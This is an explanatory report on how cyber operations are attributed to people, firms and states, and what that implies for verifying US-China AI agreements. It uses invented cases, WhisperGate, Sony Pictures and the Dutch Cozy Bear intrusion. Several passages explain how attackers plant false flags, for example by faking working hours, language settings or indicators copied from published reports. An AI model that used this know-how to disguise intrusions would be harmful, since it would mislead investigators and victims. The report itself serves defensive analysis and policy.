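# Attributing cyber operations and what it implies for verifying AI agreements

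## What attribution and verification mean

If a state broke an international agreement on artificial intelligence, other states would have to detect the violation and show who was responsible. Governments already face a version of this problem with cyber operations, which use computer networks to steal, change or disrupt what is on somebody else's machines. Attribution is the judgment of who carried out, ordered or is responsible for such an operation. Verification, a term from arms control, is the process by which one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping it. An AI agreement may need both, because some of the things it might forbid happen inside buildings with known owners, and others happen over networks where the culprit can hide.

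Identifying a culprit is different from proving the case to others. An intelligence service can be quite sure who was responsible but unwilling to publish any of its evidence, because that would reveal the source. Its government may then fail to convince even its allies.

### The levels of attribution

In an invented case, an AI company in a country called Astria discovers that somebody copied the files of an unreleased model over one weekend. The question "Who did it?" has at least four kinds of answer: a machine, a person, an organisation and a state.

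The company's logs show that the files went to a server in a third country. This identifies the machine, but the investigators still know very little about who used it, because anyone with a payment card can rent such a server and an intruder has good reason to choose a misleading location.

Whoever rented the server reused an email address that someone had once used to advertise a motorbike. The address leads the investigators to a person, Viktor, a programmer who lives in a country called Boravia. (They might instead find that an AI agent ran the intrusion. They would then need to identify the person who started the agent, who may not have intended the intrusion.) Viktor works for a small security firm. He could have been moonlighting, but several of his colleagues had used the same server during office hours in the month before, which points to the firm itself.

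The firm has a contract with Boravia's interior ministry and also has a dozen private clients. The ministry may have ordered the theft, bought the files afterwards, or learned of it only from the news. Astria would respond very differently to each, but the logs on the victim's machines look the same in all three cases.

Confidence falls with each step in a chain like this. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the investigators are 95% sure they have the right server. If they do, they are 90% sure that Viktor rented it. If he did, they are 80% sure he was acting for the firm, and if the firm did the work, they are 60% sure that the ministry gave the order. The chance that the whole story is true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 41%. The chance that the ministry was behind the theft is somewhat higher, since it could be guilty even if the investigators have the wrong programmer.

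Investigators don't have to establish the levels in order, though. If Astria's intelligence service overhears a Boravian official ordering the theft, it can attribute the theft to the state without ever learning that Viktor exists. Astria could also learn Viktor's name, face and home address but never find out whether the ministry was involved.

How far up investigators need to trace an operation depends on what the states promised each other. If Boravia promised only that its government would not steal AI models, Astria has to trace the theft to the ministry. If Boravia promised to stop anyone on its territory from stealing them, Astria can complain once it has traced the theft to Viktor and his firm, and the ministry's role matters much less. The drafters of an agreement therefore have some control over how hard attribution will be. But the second promise makes governments answer for people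 they may not control, and many will not want to sign it.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

Astria's cyber agency now writes an assessment that attributes the operation to the firm with high confidence and to the ministry with moderate confidence. This is technical attribution, which means using evidence to link an operation to an actor. The word "technical" is slightly misleading, because the evidence can come from a recruited spy or a tapped phone as well as from server logs.

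The cabinet then has to decide whether to name Boravia, name only the firm, or say nothing. That decision is political attribution, and it depends on matters outside the agency's assessment, such as a pending trade deal with Boravia or the chance that allies will join the accusation. Legal attribution is a finding that Boravia is responsible under international law. For a private firm's conduct, that finding can depend on whether the ministry instructed, directed or controlled it.

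Chinese and European lawyers draw the same distinctions. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), four academics from a Sino-European working group argue that only legal attribution can establish that a state has committed an internationally wrongful act. They advise governments against making public accusations with too little support. They also found that Chinese and European views agree that an accuser must substantiate its charge, but differ on how strict the standard of evidence should be, particularly when a state plans to take countermeasures on its own. The four don't speak for any government, and none of them works at an American institution. Still, a common vocabulary is some help to anyone hoping to write an AI agreement that includes China.

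The three kinds of attribution don't always match. A government can make a public accusation on weak evidence, or stay silent for years despite strong evidence. The number of public accusations is therefore a poor guide to how often states know who attacked them.

### How verification differs

In verification, inspectors usually know who signed the agreement and what it requires, and have to find out whether that party has broken it. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear programmes, compare the uranium a state has declared with the uranium they can measure at its plants. If some is missing, they already know which state has to account for it. In attribution, investigators start from a known event, such as the copied model files, and have to work out who caused it from candidates all over the world.

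That difference in starting point affects access, timing and the likely mistakes. A state under verification has agreed to some monitoring. Its treaty partners can ask for records or a visit, and they learn something if it refuses. Boravia made no such agreement when Viktor rented his server. Verification can also run routinely for years before any harm occurs, whereas attribution has to wait for an incident. Verifiers worry mostly about missing a violation, while investigators of a cyber operation can also blame the wrong country, sometimes because the real culprit planted evidence against it (a false flag).

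Verification also requires attribution when a monitoring system detects a violation but doesn't identify who committed it. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa, of the kind an atmospheric nuclear explosion produces. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many others have thought it was, and they usually suspect Israel. The satellite detected the flash as it was designed to, but people still disagree about who was responsible.

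Verifying an AI agreement would also sometimes require attribution. If Astria and Boravia promise not to turn AI agents on each other's hospitals, a breach would be a cyber operation, and Astria could prove it only by attributing the operation to Boravia. If they instead promise to declare every data centre above a certain size, Astria could look for undeclared ones by satellite or inspection. It would need attribution only in marginal cases, for instance if a very large data centre turned up in a third country under the name of a shell company.

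### What the United States and China have agreed

The understandings that actually exist between the two leading AI powers in December 2026 are much thinner than either of those promises.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke then of a protocol on best practices, meant to keep AI models away from non-state actors. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counts a session at the September trade talks in the United States as the first round of the dialogue.

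Later in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name, and schedules the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text says "AI" and "in" November. These differences are trivial, but the two texts share a more serious gap. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

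The two governments also promised in September to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work may matter as much as the AI channel, because an intrusion that looks like the start of an attack is primarily a military matter.

The incident channel can make attribution easier. If an AI system run by an American laboratory strays into a Chinese network and Washington reports it, Beijing hardly needs to investigate who was responsible, though it may doubt that the intrusion was an accident. If Washington stays silent, Beijing faces the same attribution problem that Astria had with its missing files.

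The November understanding sounds the most like an arms-control commitment. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By one of his accounts, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. By another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks a single target without human involvement would break the first version but quite possibly not the second.

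The Chinese account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always stays under human control, but the article mentions no agreement on military decisions. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured some minimum of safeguards but had not discussed what that minimum would be. The public therefore knows about the military understanding mostly from one American official's description.

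Neither government has described how it would check the other's compliance. The public accounts of the three meetings include no provision for inspections, declarations or an exchange of records about compliance. The nearest thing is in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in which Bessent looked forward to an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange would not let either side find out whether the other had tested a model.

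Attribution would not settle whether a state had broken a ban on strikes without human approval. Suppose Boravia's drones sink an Astrian ship and nobody disputes whose drones they were. Attribution to the state has succeeded, but Astria still does not know whether a human officer approved the strike. The evidence for that is in Boravia's command records and its officers' memories. Compliance is unusually hard to verify here because the absence of a person from the decision leaves no particular mark on the target.

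One reply is that such an understanding needs no checking. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, wanted the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, with neither side giving anything up in return for the other's restraint. They pointed to the 2024 declarations by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In their view, each leader thought this wise for his own country whatever the other did, so there was no bargain to cheat on. The November understanding may well be similar. The argument is weaker for conventional forces, though, because a military that lets its machines decide faster could gain an edge, so each side has some reason to care whether the other is keeping its word.

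Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, would seek agreements that put some constraints on AI development in both countries. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests red lines on issues such as model theft and cyber operations that use AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think all of this is too ambitious for now, and the American position in September was consistent with their view. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. But if the talks do move in that direction, limits on development could depend largely on verification, while Triolo's red lines on theft and cyber operations would depend on attribution from the first day.

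No further round of the dialogue appears to have taken place publicly since Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

There are roughly four views on whether attribution could support an AI agreement. Some hold that states with good intelligence services can work out who was behind the attacks that matter, regardless of what the public sees. Others regard a public accusation as a political act and a poor substitute for an impartial finding, because governments time and word it to suit their interests. A more recent worry is that AI removes clues to who was responsible, because code and commands written by a model no longer carry the habits of the people who used to write them. Still others would rely on attribution as little as possible and base AI agreements on inspectors counting chips, visiting sites and interviewing people.

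## How investigators get from traces to a suspect

All four views depend on how much investigators can learn about an intruder from the traces of an intrusion. An investigation usually starts with an indicator of compromise, a technical sign that someone has been on a network without permission. It might be a login at a strange hour, or a file that matches known malware (software that damages other people's computers or takes control of them).

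### Collecting the traces

Intruders can't avoid leaving traces. Taking over a computer requires a lot of interaction with it, which creates files, log entries and network traffic (Kazakova, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2022, *'Unpacking' technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*). Some of these records are outside the victim's network, for instance with its internet provider, where the intruder can't easily delete them.

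*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) sorts these indicators by complexity. An atomic indicator is a single item, such as an email address or an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet). A computed indicator comes from a calculation. The usual example is a file's hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. A behavioural indicator is a pattern of actions, such as sending junior employees a run of emails in one style and then logging in remotely to other machines.

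Avoiding recognition is often much easier than getting somebody else blamed. Anyone can abandon an IP address in minutes or change a file's hash with a trivial edit, so investigators learn little when they find no match. But an attacker who wants to work from a rival's server has to get into it first. When investigators judge a suspect's guilt, they usually need to consider how hard it would be to frame someone, rather than how hard it would be to avoid recognition.

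The records may also be unreliable. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives each source a letter from A to F for reliability and each piece of information a number from 1 to 6 for credibility. Its own monitoring data starts at A, but analysts can lower the grade if the intruder seems to have interfered with the logging.

### Grouping related intrusions

Analysts can seldom identify an attacker from a single intrusion, so they look for similar ones. Suppose a bank receives an email with a malicious attachment. A second bank then finds a file with the same hash on its machines, and a blog post connects that hash to a suspected email campaign. Unit 42 would then open a numbered "activity cluster". The cluster can become a temporary threat group once analysts are confident that one actor is behind it, normally after at least six months of observation. Unit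 42 gives the group a proper name, such as Stinky Libra, only once it has several pieces of evidence about each of the following: the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

Even when analysts name a group, the name refers to a set of intrusions. When they write that APT41 was responsible for an attack, they mean that the attack belongs with others under the same label. Kazakova and colleagues note that the analysts have not found an address for the police to raid.

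Security companies see different victims and therefore define hacking groups differently. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, note that the group CrowdStrike calls Fancy Bear is APT28 to Mandiant and Sofacy to Kaspersky. Names for the same group can be matched, but when one company's group covers only half of another's, neither has an exact equivalent. Analysts can also file a tool under the wrong group. Everyone who later finds the tool is then likely to blame that group too, and Kazakova and colleagues warn that one such error can mislead the whole industry for years.

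### Code and infrastructure

Shared code is strong evidence if the attackers wrote it themselves and nobody else has it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, was discovered in 2010. In 2011 the security company Symantec studied Duqu, a spying tool, and concluded that its creators had Stuxnet's source code, the version that programmers write and edit. Outsiders had only the finished program. Rid and Buchanan report that researchers were therefore reasonably certain that the same people wrote both.

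Most cases are less clear, because anyone can download good tools for free. Groups that work for the same sponsor also share tools, and FireEye, another security company, has described "digital quartermasters" that supply the same software to several groups. A match may then identify the supplier but not the user. Kazakova and colleagues think that attribution by tools is in decline for these reasons.

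How hard it is to fake a code match depends on which part of the code matches. Anyone can copy a public tool, and surface details are easy to forge. The malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, carried a false header that made it resemble North Korean work. Building a new program from someone else's unpublished source code is very hard without stealing the code first.

Analysts can link operations through the servers, domains and accounts behind them. If two seemingly unrelated attacks use the same server at the same time, the same people are probably behind both. When the servers differ, analysts can still compare habits, such as which reseller the attackers rent from or how they configure a new machine. Rented servers also leave billing records. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* cites the American indictment of twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence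 service, for breaking into the Democratic National Committee. Prosecutors showed that one pool of cryptocurrency had paid for servers and related domains.

An impostor can easily copy a server's settings if someone has published them. Faking a payment trail is much harder because the impostor would need access to the suspect's money or accounts. However, private security companies often can't see payments because they have no power to demand the records.

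### Habits, working hours and language

The order in which attackers type commands inside a network can be distinctive. Kazakova and colleagues explain that large groups need strict procedures so that one operator can fill in for another. As a result, defenders may see the same sequence at several victims. These habits are known as the group's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).

The details of how a group operates help identify it more than the general techniques it uses. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry for phishing (tricking people by email or message into opening something harmful), but so many groups do this that a match does almost nothing to identify the attacker. North Korea's Lazarus Group has for years approached employees of cryptocurrency companies with offers of highly paid jobs, and a match with that pattern is more informative. *AURA*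 (Rani and Shukla, 2025) treats behaviour as a more lasting signal than files and addresses, which attackers reuse, disguise or replace.

Imitating a published habit once is easy, but keeping up another group's routine for months, including the unpublished parts, takes discipline and good intelligence about that group. AI may be making sustained imitation easier.

Working hours are much weaker evidence. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors described command servers that were active during business hours in Shanghai and switched off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. This pattern suggests salaried staff in a particular time zone, but Singapore, Manila and Perth share Shanghai's time zone, and anyone can shift the pattern by working nights or resetting a clock. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns "easy to fake", though investigators often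 use them to support a theory they already hold.

Language clues can also be forged. In 2014 Kaspersky described Careto, a spying operation with servers in many countries, few of them Spanish-speaking. The programmers' machines had Spanish language settings, and the code contained slang that Kaspersky's researchers thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use. A forger can change a language setting in seconds. Convincing slang takes more effort, but a forger could hire a Spanish speaker.

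Attackers' mistakes can be more useful than any of this, because they sometimes lead to a person. One CrowdStrike researcher used registration data to connect an online nickname, "cpyy", to Chen Ping, who had a public photo album with a folder named "office". Military hats and details of the buildings in the pictures led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Faking such a trail would mean maintaining a false life online for years, though planting one old email address is far easier. According to Rid and Buchanan, both FireEye and Kaspersky were sceptical of research into online personas.

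### Asking who benefits

The choice of target can reveal a motive. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence service. Occasionally the code shows what the attackers were looking for. Malware from the Ouroboros operation, for example, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) also lists evidence from outside the network, including political tensions and public claims of responsibility.

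Motive is easy to fake, because an attacker can strike when another country has an obvious reason to and doesn't have to forge anything. Investigators who rely on motive are also more prone to prejudice. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, on thin evidence, that Iran ordered it.

The skill an attack requires is better evidence, because attackers can't fake abilities they lack. Stuxnet's developers needed exact knowledge of the machinery at Natanz and probably centrifuges of the same model to test the malware on. Hardly anyone except a few governments could have managed that. A crude attack doesn't rule out a state, though, because a capable state can easily imitate a less skilled criminal gang.

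### The Q Model

Rid and Buchanan divide this work into three levels of questions, which they call the Q Model. Tactical questions concern how the attackers got in, what code they ran and which servers they used. Operational questions concern what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. At this level, analysts combine the technical findings with other information and develop competing explanations. Strategic questions concern who is responsible, why they did it and how much it matters.

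In the Astria case, the tactical question is what route the stolen model files took. The operational question is whether Viktor was moonlighting. The strategic questions are whether the ministry wanted the theft and what Astria should do about it.

Political tension can prompt investigators to search for an intrusion nobody has noticed yet, and technicians may re-examine the logs when a new suspect emerges. Analysts repeatedly told Rid and Buchanan that a checklist would not fit real cases, so their model is a set of questions with no fixed order.

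Investigators become less confident as they move towards the strategic level, as they did in Astria, because they can tell from logs which file an intruder opened but rarely why. More detail from the same logs doesn't help much, so governments turn to other sources, including secret intelligence. Senior officials should also challenge the analysts' conclusion and ask for alternatives. If the stakes are high enough, they can have a separate team repeat the whole investigation.

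Communicating the result is also part of the model. Publishing evidence lets outsiders correct it. It can also produce new evidence, such as how quickly and neatly the exposed group shuts down, which gives clues to its organisation. Careto's operators dismantled the operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After Mandiant exposed the Chinese group APT1 in 2013, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for months.

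Rid and Buchanan argue more broadly that attribution is a matter of degree, and that its quality depends on the skill, time and money a government is willing to commit. Their cases support this fairly well, but they don't test whether teams that use the model get the right answer more often. They also deliberately leave open how much weight each clue deserves, because they distrust formulas.

### Stating confidence

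Analysts usually end an investigation with a conclusion and a level of confidence in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the American definitions, which come from a 2018 intelligence guide. High confidence means investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party was responsible and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to an actor but has significant gaps.

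In *Confidence assessment*, the security company Sophos uses "beyond a reasonable doubt" to describe high confidence, but it means something slightly different from the standard for a criminal verdict. Sophos has high confidence in a judgment when it is supported by good reporting from several sources, relies on few assumptions and carries a low chance of deception. It adds that such a judgment may still be wrong. A minister who hears "high confidence" could reasonably understand it either as Sophos does or as the criminal standard.

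Analysts can also go wrong by testing only their favourite theory. Zeltser recommends the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list all plausible culprits and ask which evidence fits or contradicts each one. They then set aside any clue that fits every suspect equally well, even if it looked impressive at first.

*Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that governments gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of the official public accusations it studied.

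### WhisperGate

On 13 January 2022, about six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers used destructive malware called WhisperGate against Ukrainian government bodies. They also defaced government websites with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish, posing as Polish hackers. Most investigators seem not to have believed this, but it took them more than two years to agree publicly on which part of the Russian state was responsible.

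Adamov and Carlsson trace how the labels for the group behind WhisperGate changed. Microsoft first used a provisional label, DEV-0586. Within a week, CrowdStrike wrote that the malware resembled NotPetya, a destructive program from Sandworm, a GRU group (Unit 74455). In March CrowdStrike told Congress about a separate Russian group, Ember Bear. Ukraine, Britain and the United States blamed the GRU in 2022 but, according to the news site The Record, disclosed no further details. As late as February 2023, the Slovak security company ESET attributed WhisperGate and a series of later attacks to Sandworm "with varying degrees of confidence". Adamov had also pointed to Sandworm in earlier research because the techniques were similar.

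The attribution later changed. In June 2023 Microsoft's *Cadet Blizzard emerges as a novel and distinct Russian threat actor* renamed DEV-0586 Cadet Blizzard after a year's investigation and expressed "high confidence" in its analysis. Microsoft held that the group worked independently of Sandworm. In September 2024 the FBI, CISA and NSA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target U.S. and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2024) attributed the attack to GRU Unit 29155. On the same day a US court unsealed an indictment of five of the unit's officers and a young Russian civilian, Amin Stigal. Who did what may still be unsettled, because in 2025 the investigative outlet The Insider, which had obtained logs from an unprotected GRU server, reported that Stigal's father had actually run the campaigns.

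The investigators were right about the service early on, but several were wrong about the unit, as one would expect from the evidence. Destructive malware in Ukrainian ministries just before an invasion is much more probable if the GRU was responsible than if a criminal gang was, but it is about equally probable whichever GRU unit was responsible. Unit 29155 was also not an obvious suspect, since it was better known for poisonings and sabotage than for hacking. Investigators needed more specific clues to tell the two units apart. For example, WhisperGate's operators and Ember Bear both stored malicious files on the chat service Discord, and one set of WhisperGate links contained SaintBot, a tool that Ember Bear was known to use.

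Adamov and Carlsson then tested whether software could identify the right group. They trained eight standard machine-learning classifiers on the indicators and techniques of ten Russian-linked groups, then gave the classifiers the evidence from WhisperGate. These are the results for the two leading suspects.

| Classifier | Ember Bear (Unit 29155) | Sandworm |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 35% | 22% |
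| Decision tree | 37% | 31% |
| Random forest | 31% | 39% |
| AdaBoost | 0% | 94% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 90% |
| Radial support vector machine | 6% | 69% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 92% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 92% |

Five of the eight classifiers ranked Sandworm first and three ranked Ember Bear first. The most confident results contradicted each other. Naive Bayes gave Ember Bear 92% and Sandworm 0%, while AdaBoost gave Sandworm 94% and Ember Bear 0%. An investigator who ran only one of these programs could have been very confident in the wrong group. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/49, which suggests that each classifier assigned 49 separate pieces of evidence to groups and reported each group's share, so the percentages probably aren't the chances that a group was responsible.

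Adamov and Carlsson also gave the evidence to ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked for the five likeliest culprits. It put Sandworm first at 80% and left Ember Bear off the list. The five figures totaled 330%, so they can't be the probabilities of rival explanations either. The evidence file named no threat group, but ChatGPT's answer listed WhisperGate among the indicators, so the model may have been repeating old press coverage.

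The researchers next gave the model intelligence reports about Ember Bear, and it then ranked Ember Bear first at 85%, with Sandworm at 75%. Adamov and Carlsson regard this as evidence that a language model with the right context can solve the attribution problem. It's hard to agree, because the model's reply began by noting that the data was "associated with" Ember Bear, so it had more or less been given the answer. A fairer test would have supplied equally good reports on every suspect. Today's models reason far better, but they could also have learned the answer from the 2024 indictment, so WhisperGate is no longer much use as a test.

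In AURA, an attribution system designed by Rani and Shukla, several AI agents search a library of threat reports, attribute the attack to a group and write out the reasons. One agent checks whether the retrieved reports are relevant, because irrelevant ones could lead the system to blame the wrong group. This check is sensible, but even relevant reports can bias the answer toward one suspect if the library has little on the others.

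### Why dependence matters more than the number of clues

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a clue. It is the probability of finding the clue if the suspect did it, divided by the probability of finding it if someone else did. To update their view of a suspect, investigators multiply their starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each new clue.

Suppose somebody breaks into a hospital in Astria, and investigators suspect a Boravian threat group called Heron. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) Heron often attacks Astria but so do others, and the investigators start with odds of 1:4, or a 20% chance that Heron did it. They then find three clues:

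- The malware shares code with Heron's. They would expect this in 60% of Heron's intrusions and 10% of other people's, a likelihood ratio of 6.
- The servers have the settings Heron prefers. They would expect this in 50% of Heron's intrusions and 10% of others, a ratio of 5.
- The intruders worked Boravian office hours. This fits 80% of Heron's intrusions and 40% of others, a ratio of 2.

The odds are now 1/4 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Many governments would be willing to make an accusation on that basis.

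Then someone remembers that a security company published a long report on Heron last year, with samples of its code and a description of its server settings. Another group could have copied both from the report. The multiplication is valid only if each ratio takes account of the clues before it:

ratio for code and servers together = ratio for code × ratio for servers, given the code

A copyist who already has Heron's code may be about as likely as Heron to use these server settings. In that case, the ratio for the servers, given the code, is about 1, and the code and servers together multiply the odds by 6 instead of the 30 in the first calculation. The odds become 1/4 × 6 × 2 = 3, or 3:1, a probability of 75%. With the same three clues, the chance that Heron is innocent has risen from about one in sixteen to one in four.

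Counting the pair once is the most cautious option. If only some copyists would also have imitated the servers, the ratio for servers would lie between 1 and 5. At 2, for example, the odds would be 6:1, a probability of about 86%. However, if the investigators worked out the ratio of 6 for shared code before the report came out, that ratio is now too high, because more outsiders have the code.

Extra clues from the same report make the error worse. Suppose the report also describes ten of Heron's minor habits, such as file names and the wording of emails, and the investigators find all ten at the hospital. If they treat each as independent, with a ratio of 2, they multiply the odds by 1,024 and become practically certain. But a careful copyist would have reproduced all ten, so the odds should hardly move from 3:1.

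A single clue from a different source can raise the odds much more. If the payment for the servers leads to an account that Heron has used before and that nobody has published, a ratio of 10 might be reasonable. That would raise the odds from 3:1 to 30:1, a probability of about 97%.

Dependence between clues is often harder to spot than when they come from the same report. Zeltser gives the example of a code-signing certificate, a digital credential that identifies a program's publisher. Analysts can classify it as evidence of the attacker's tools or of the attacker's identity, but if they do both, they count it twice. Similarly, if three security companies name the same culprit but two of them relied on the third's label, they provide only one independent opinion. Unit 42 asks for corroboration from several independent sources partly to avoid counting the same evidence more than once.

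Rid and Buchanan would probably dislike this exercise, because they argue that mathematical models of cyber conflict can hide a lack of insight behind false precision. Nobody can measure how often other groups would use Heron's code, so a real investigator shouldn't put much trust in either the 94% or the 75%. The difference between them is more informative, because it came entirely from asking who else could have read the report.

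## The view that capable states can attribute the attacks that matter

The investigators of the Heron case had only the traces left at one hospital. A government with a large intelligence service usually has other evidence, and it will work much harder to trace an attack on a power grid than one on a dentist's office. Some scholars conclude that such a government can usually identify who was behind an attack that does serious harm, even if most petty intrusions go unsolved.

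### Lindsay's argument

In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that defenders become more willing and more able to identify an attacker as the value of the target rises. He therefore disagreed with the many people who saw intruders getting away with small thefts and nuisance attacks and inferred that threats of punishment could not deter cyberattacks at all.

Attackers depend on deception from their first look at a network until they leave it. An attack on a low-value target may take an afternoon, and attackers can try the same cheap tool on thousands of victims and give up on any that resist. Damaging a particular power grid takes much longer, because the attackers have to learn how its equipment works, write and test software for it, and stay hidden in the network, perhaps for months. All of this leaves traces, and one careless login may be enough to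 identify them.

The risk of exposure builds up over time. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each day of making a revealing mistake. The attacker then has a 93% chance of staying anonymous for a week, but only about a 2.5% chance of staying anonymous for a year. If the daily chance of a mistake is 0.1%, the chance of staying anonymous for a year is 69%. People who attack power grids are usually better at hiding than people who attack small targets such as dental practices, so their skill can offset much of the extra exposure from a longer operation.

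Defenders also put more effort into attributing attacks that do more harm. Taiwan's government networks faced 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). Nobody can investigate every attempt, and few would be worth investigating. If a cyberattack caused a long blackout in Taipei, every relevant agency on the island would investigate, and probably several American ones would too.

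Attackers who expect such a response may leave the most valuable targets alone. Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that attackers can't be confident of staying hidden, and that this risk makes deterrence possible. Lindsay adds that deception makes coercion harder. A state that shuts down a rival's grid to win a concession has to let the rival know who wants it.

If Lindsay is right, there should be many small anonymous attacks and very few large ones. The record so far fits this. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes persistent low-level activity against Western infrastructure, particularly from Russia and China, but no catastrophic attack on a whole country. But RUSI found it unclear whether deterrence had reduced the number or severity of attacks. Governments may have held back because they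 didn't want a war, or because crippling a whole country with a cyberattack is very hard.

The growing list of solved cases supports this view more directly. Egloff and Smeets (2021) hold in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and have attributed much of the significant activity.

### What governments can see

A security company mostly sees its customers' machines. An intelligence service may already be inside the attackers' network when they start work.

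In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that hackers from the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group called Cozy Bear in the summer of 2014. They reportedly traced the group to a university building near Red Square in Moscow, took over a security camera in the corridor, and compared pictures of the people who came and went with those of known Russian spies. The AIVD concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, ran the group. It also warned the Americans when Cozy Bear attacked the State Department in November 2014.

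This is far stronger evidence than shared code or working hours. An impostor could copy Cozy Bear's malware, but could hardly get SVR officers to enter the room where the attackers worked. The Dutch government didn't confirm the story, so outsiders have to trust the journalists and their sources. The AIVD was also already watching when the attack on the State Department began. A service without access by then may not be able to get it later, especially if the attackers are new.

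Intercepted communications can include the order to attack, which a victim's logs almost never contain. A human source, such as an accountant at a hacking contractor, may know which client paid for an operation. But careful officers don't discuss operations on the phone, recruiting a source can take years, and sources sometimes invent things for money.

Police and prosecutors have powers that are easier to use in public. With a court's approval, they can make an email company hand over messages, login records and the phone number behind an account. If they seize a server, they may find payment records or a list of the people who used it. The United States benefits most from these powers because so many of the world's email and cloud companies are American.

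### Sony Pictures

In November 2014 attackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment and began publishing its employees' private emails. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. On 19 December, 25 days after the attack became known, the FBI blamed North Korea.

The FBI's public case rested on resemblances, which the Congressional Research Service (2015) lists as links to malware that North Koreans had developed earlier, overlapping infrastructure, and tools similar to those used against South Korean banks and media outlets in 2013. Someone who had studied the earlier attacks could have copied at least some of these features. Critics called the evidence inconclusive, and officials gave them more reason to worry by not explaining how they reached their finding.

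The officials apparently knew more than they had published. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, disclosed that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide their real internet addresses, which only North Koreans used. The New York Times reported that month that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence service, had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) cites Sony as a case where experts doubted the attribution until the FBI provided more evidence.

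American prosecutors released much better public evidence in September 2018, when they unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants, covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and had sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries. The accounts connected the attack on Sony to a North Korean front company, Chosun Expo, where Park had worked. Sceptics could now follow the argument from one account to the next. North Korea denied the allegations and Park has never stood trial, but few specialists still doubt the attribution.

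The Sony attack supports Lindsay's argument fairly well. It was important enough for the president to respond, and the government apparently identified the right country in under four weeks. The public had to wait nearly four years to see comparable evidence.

### What allies share

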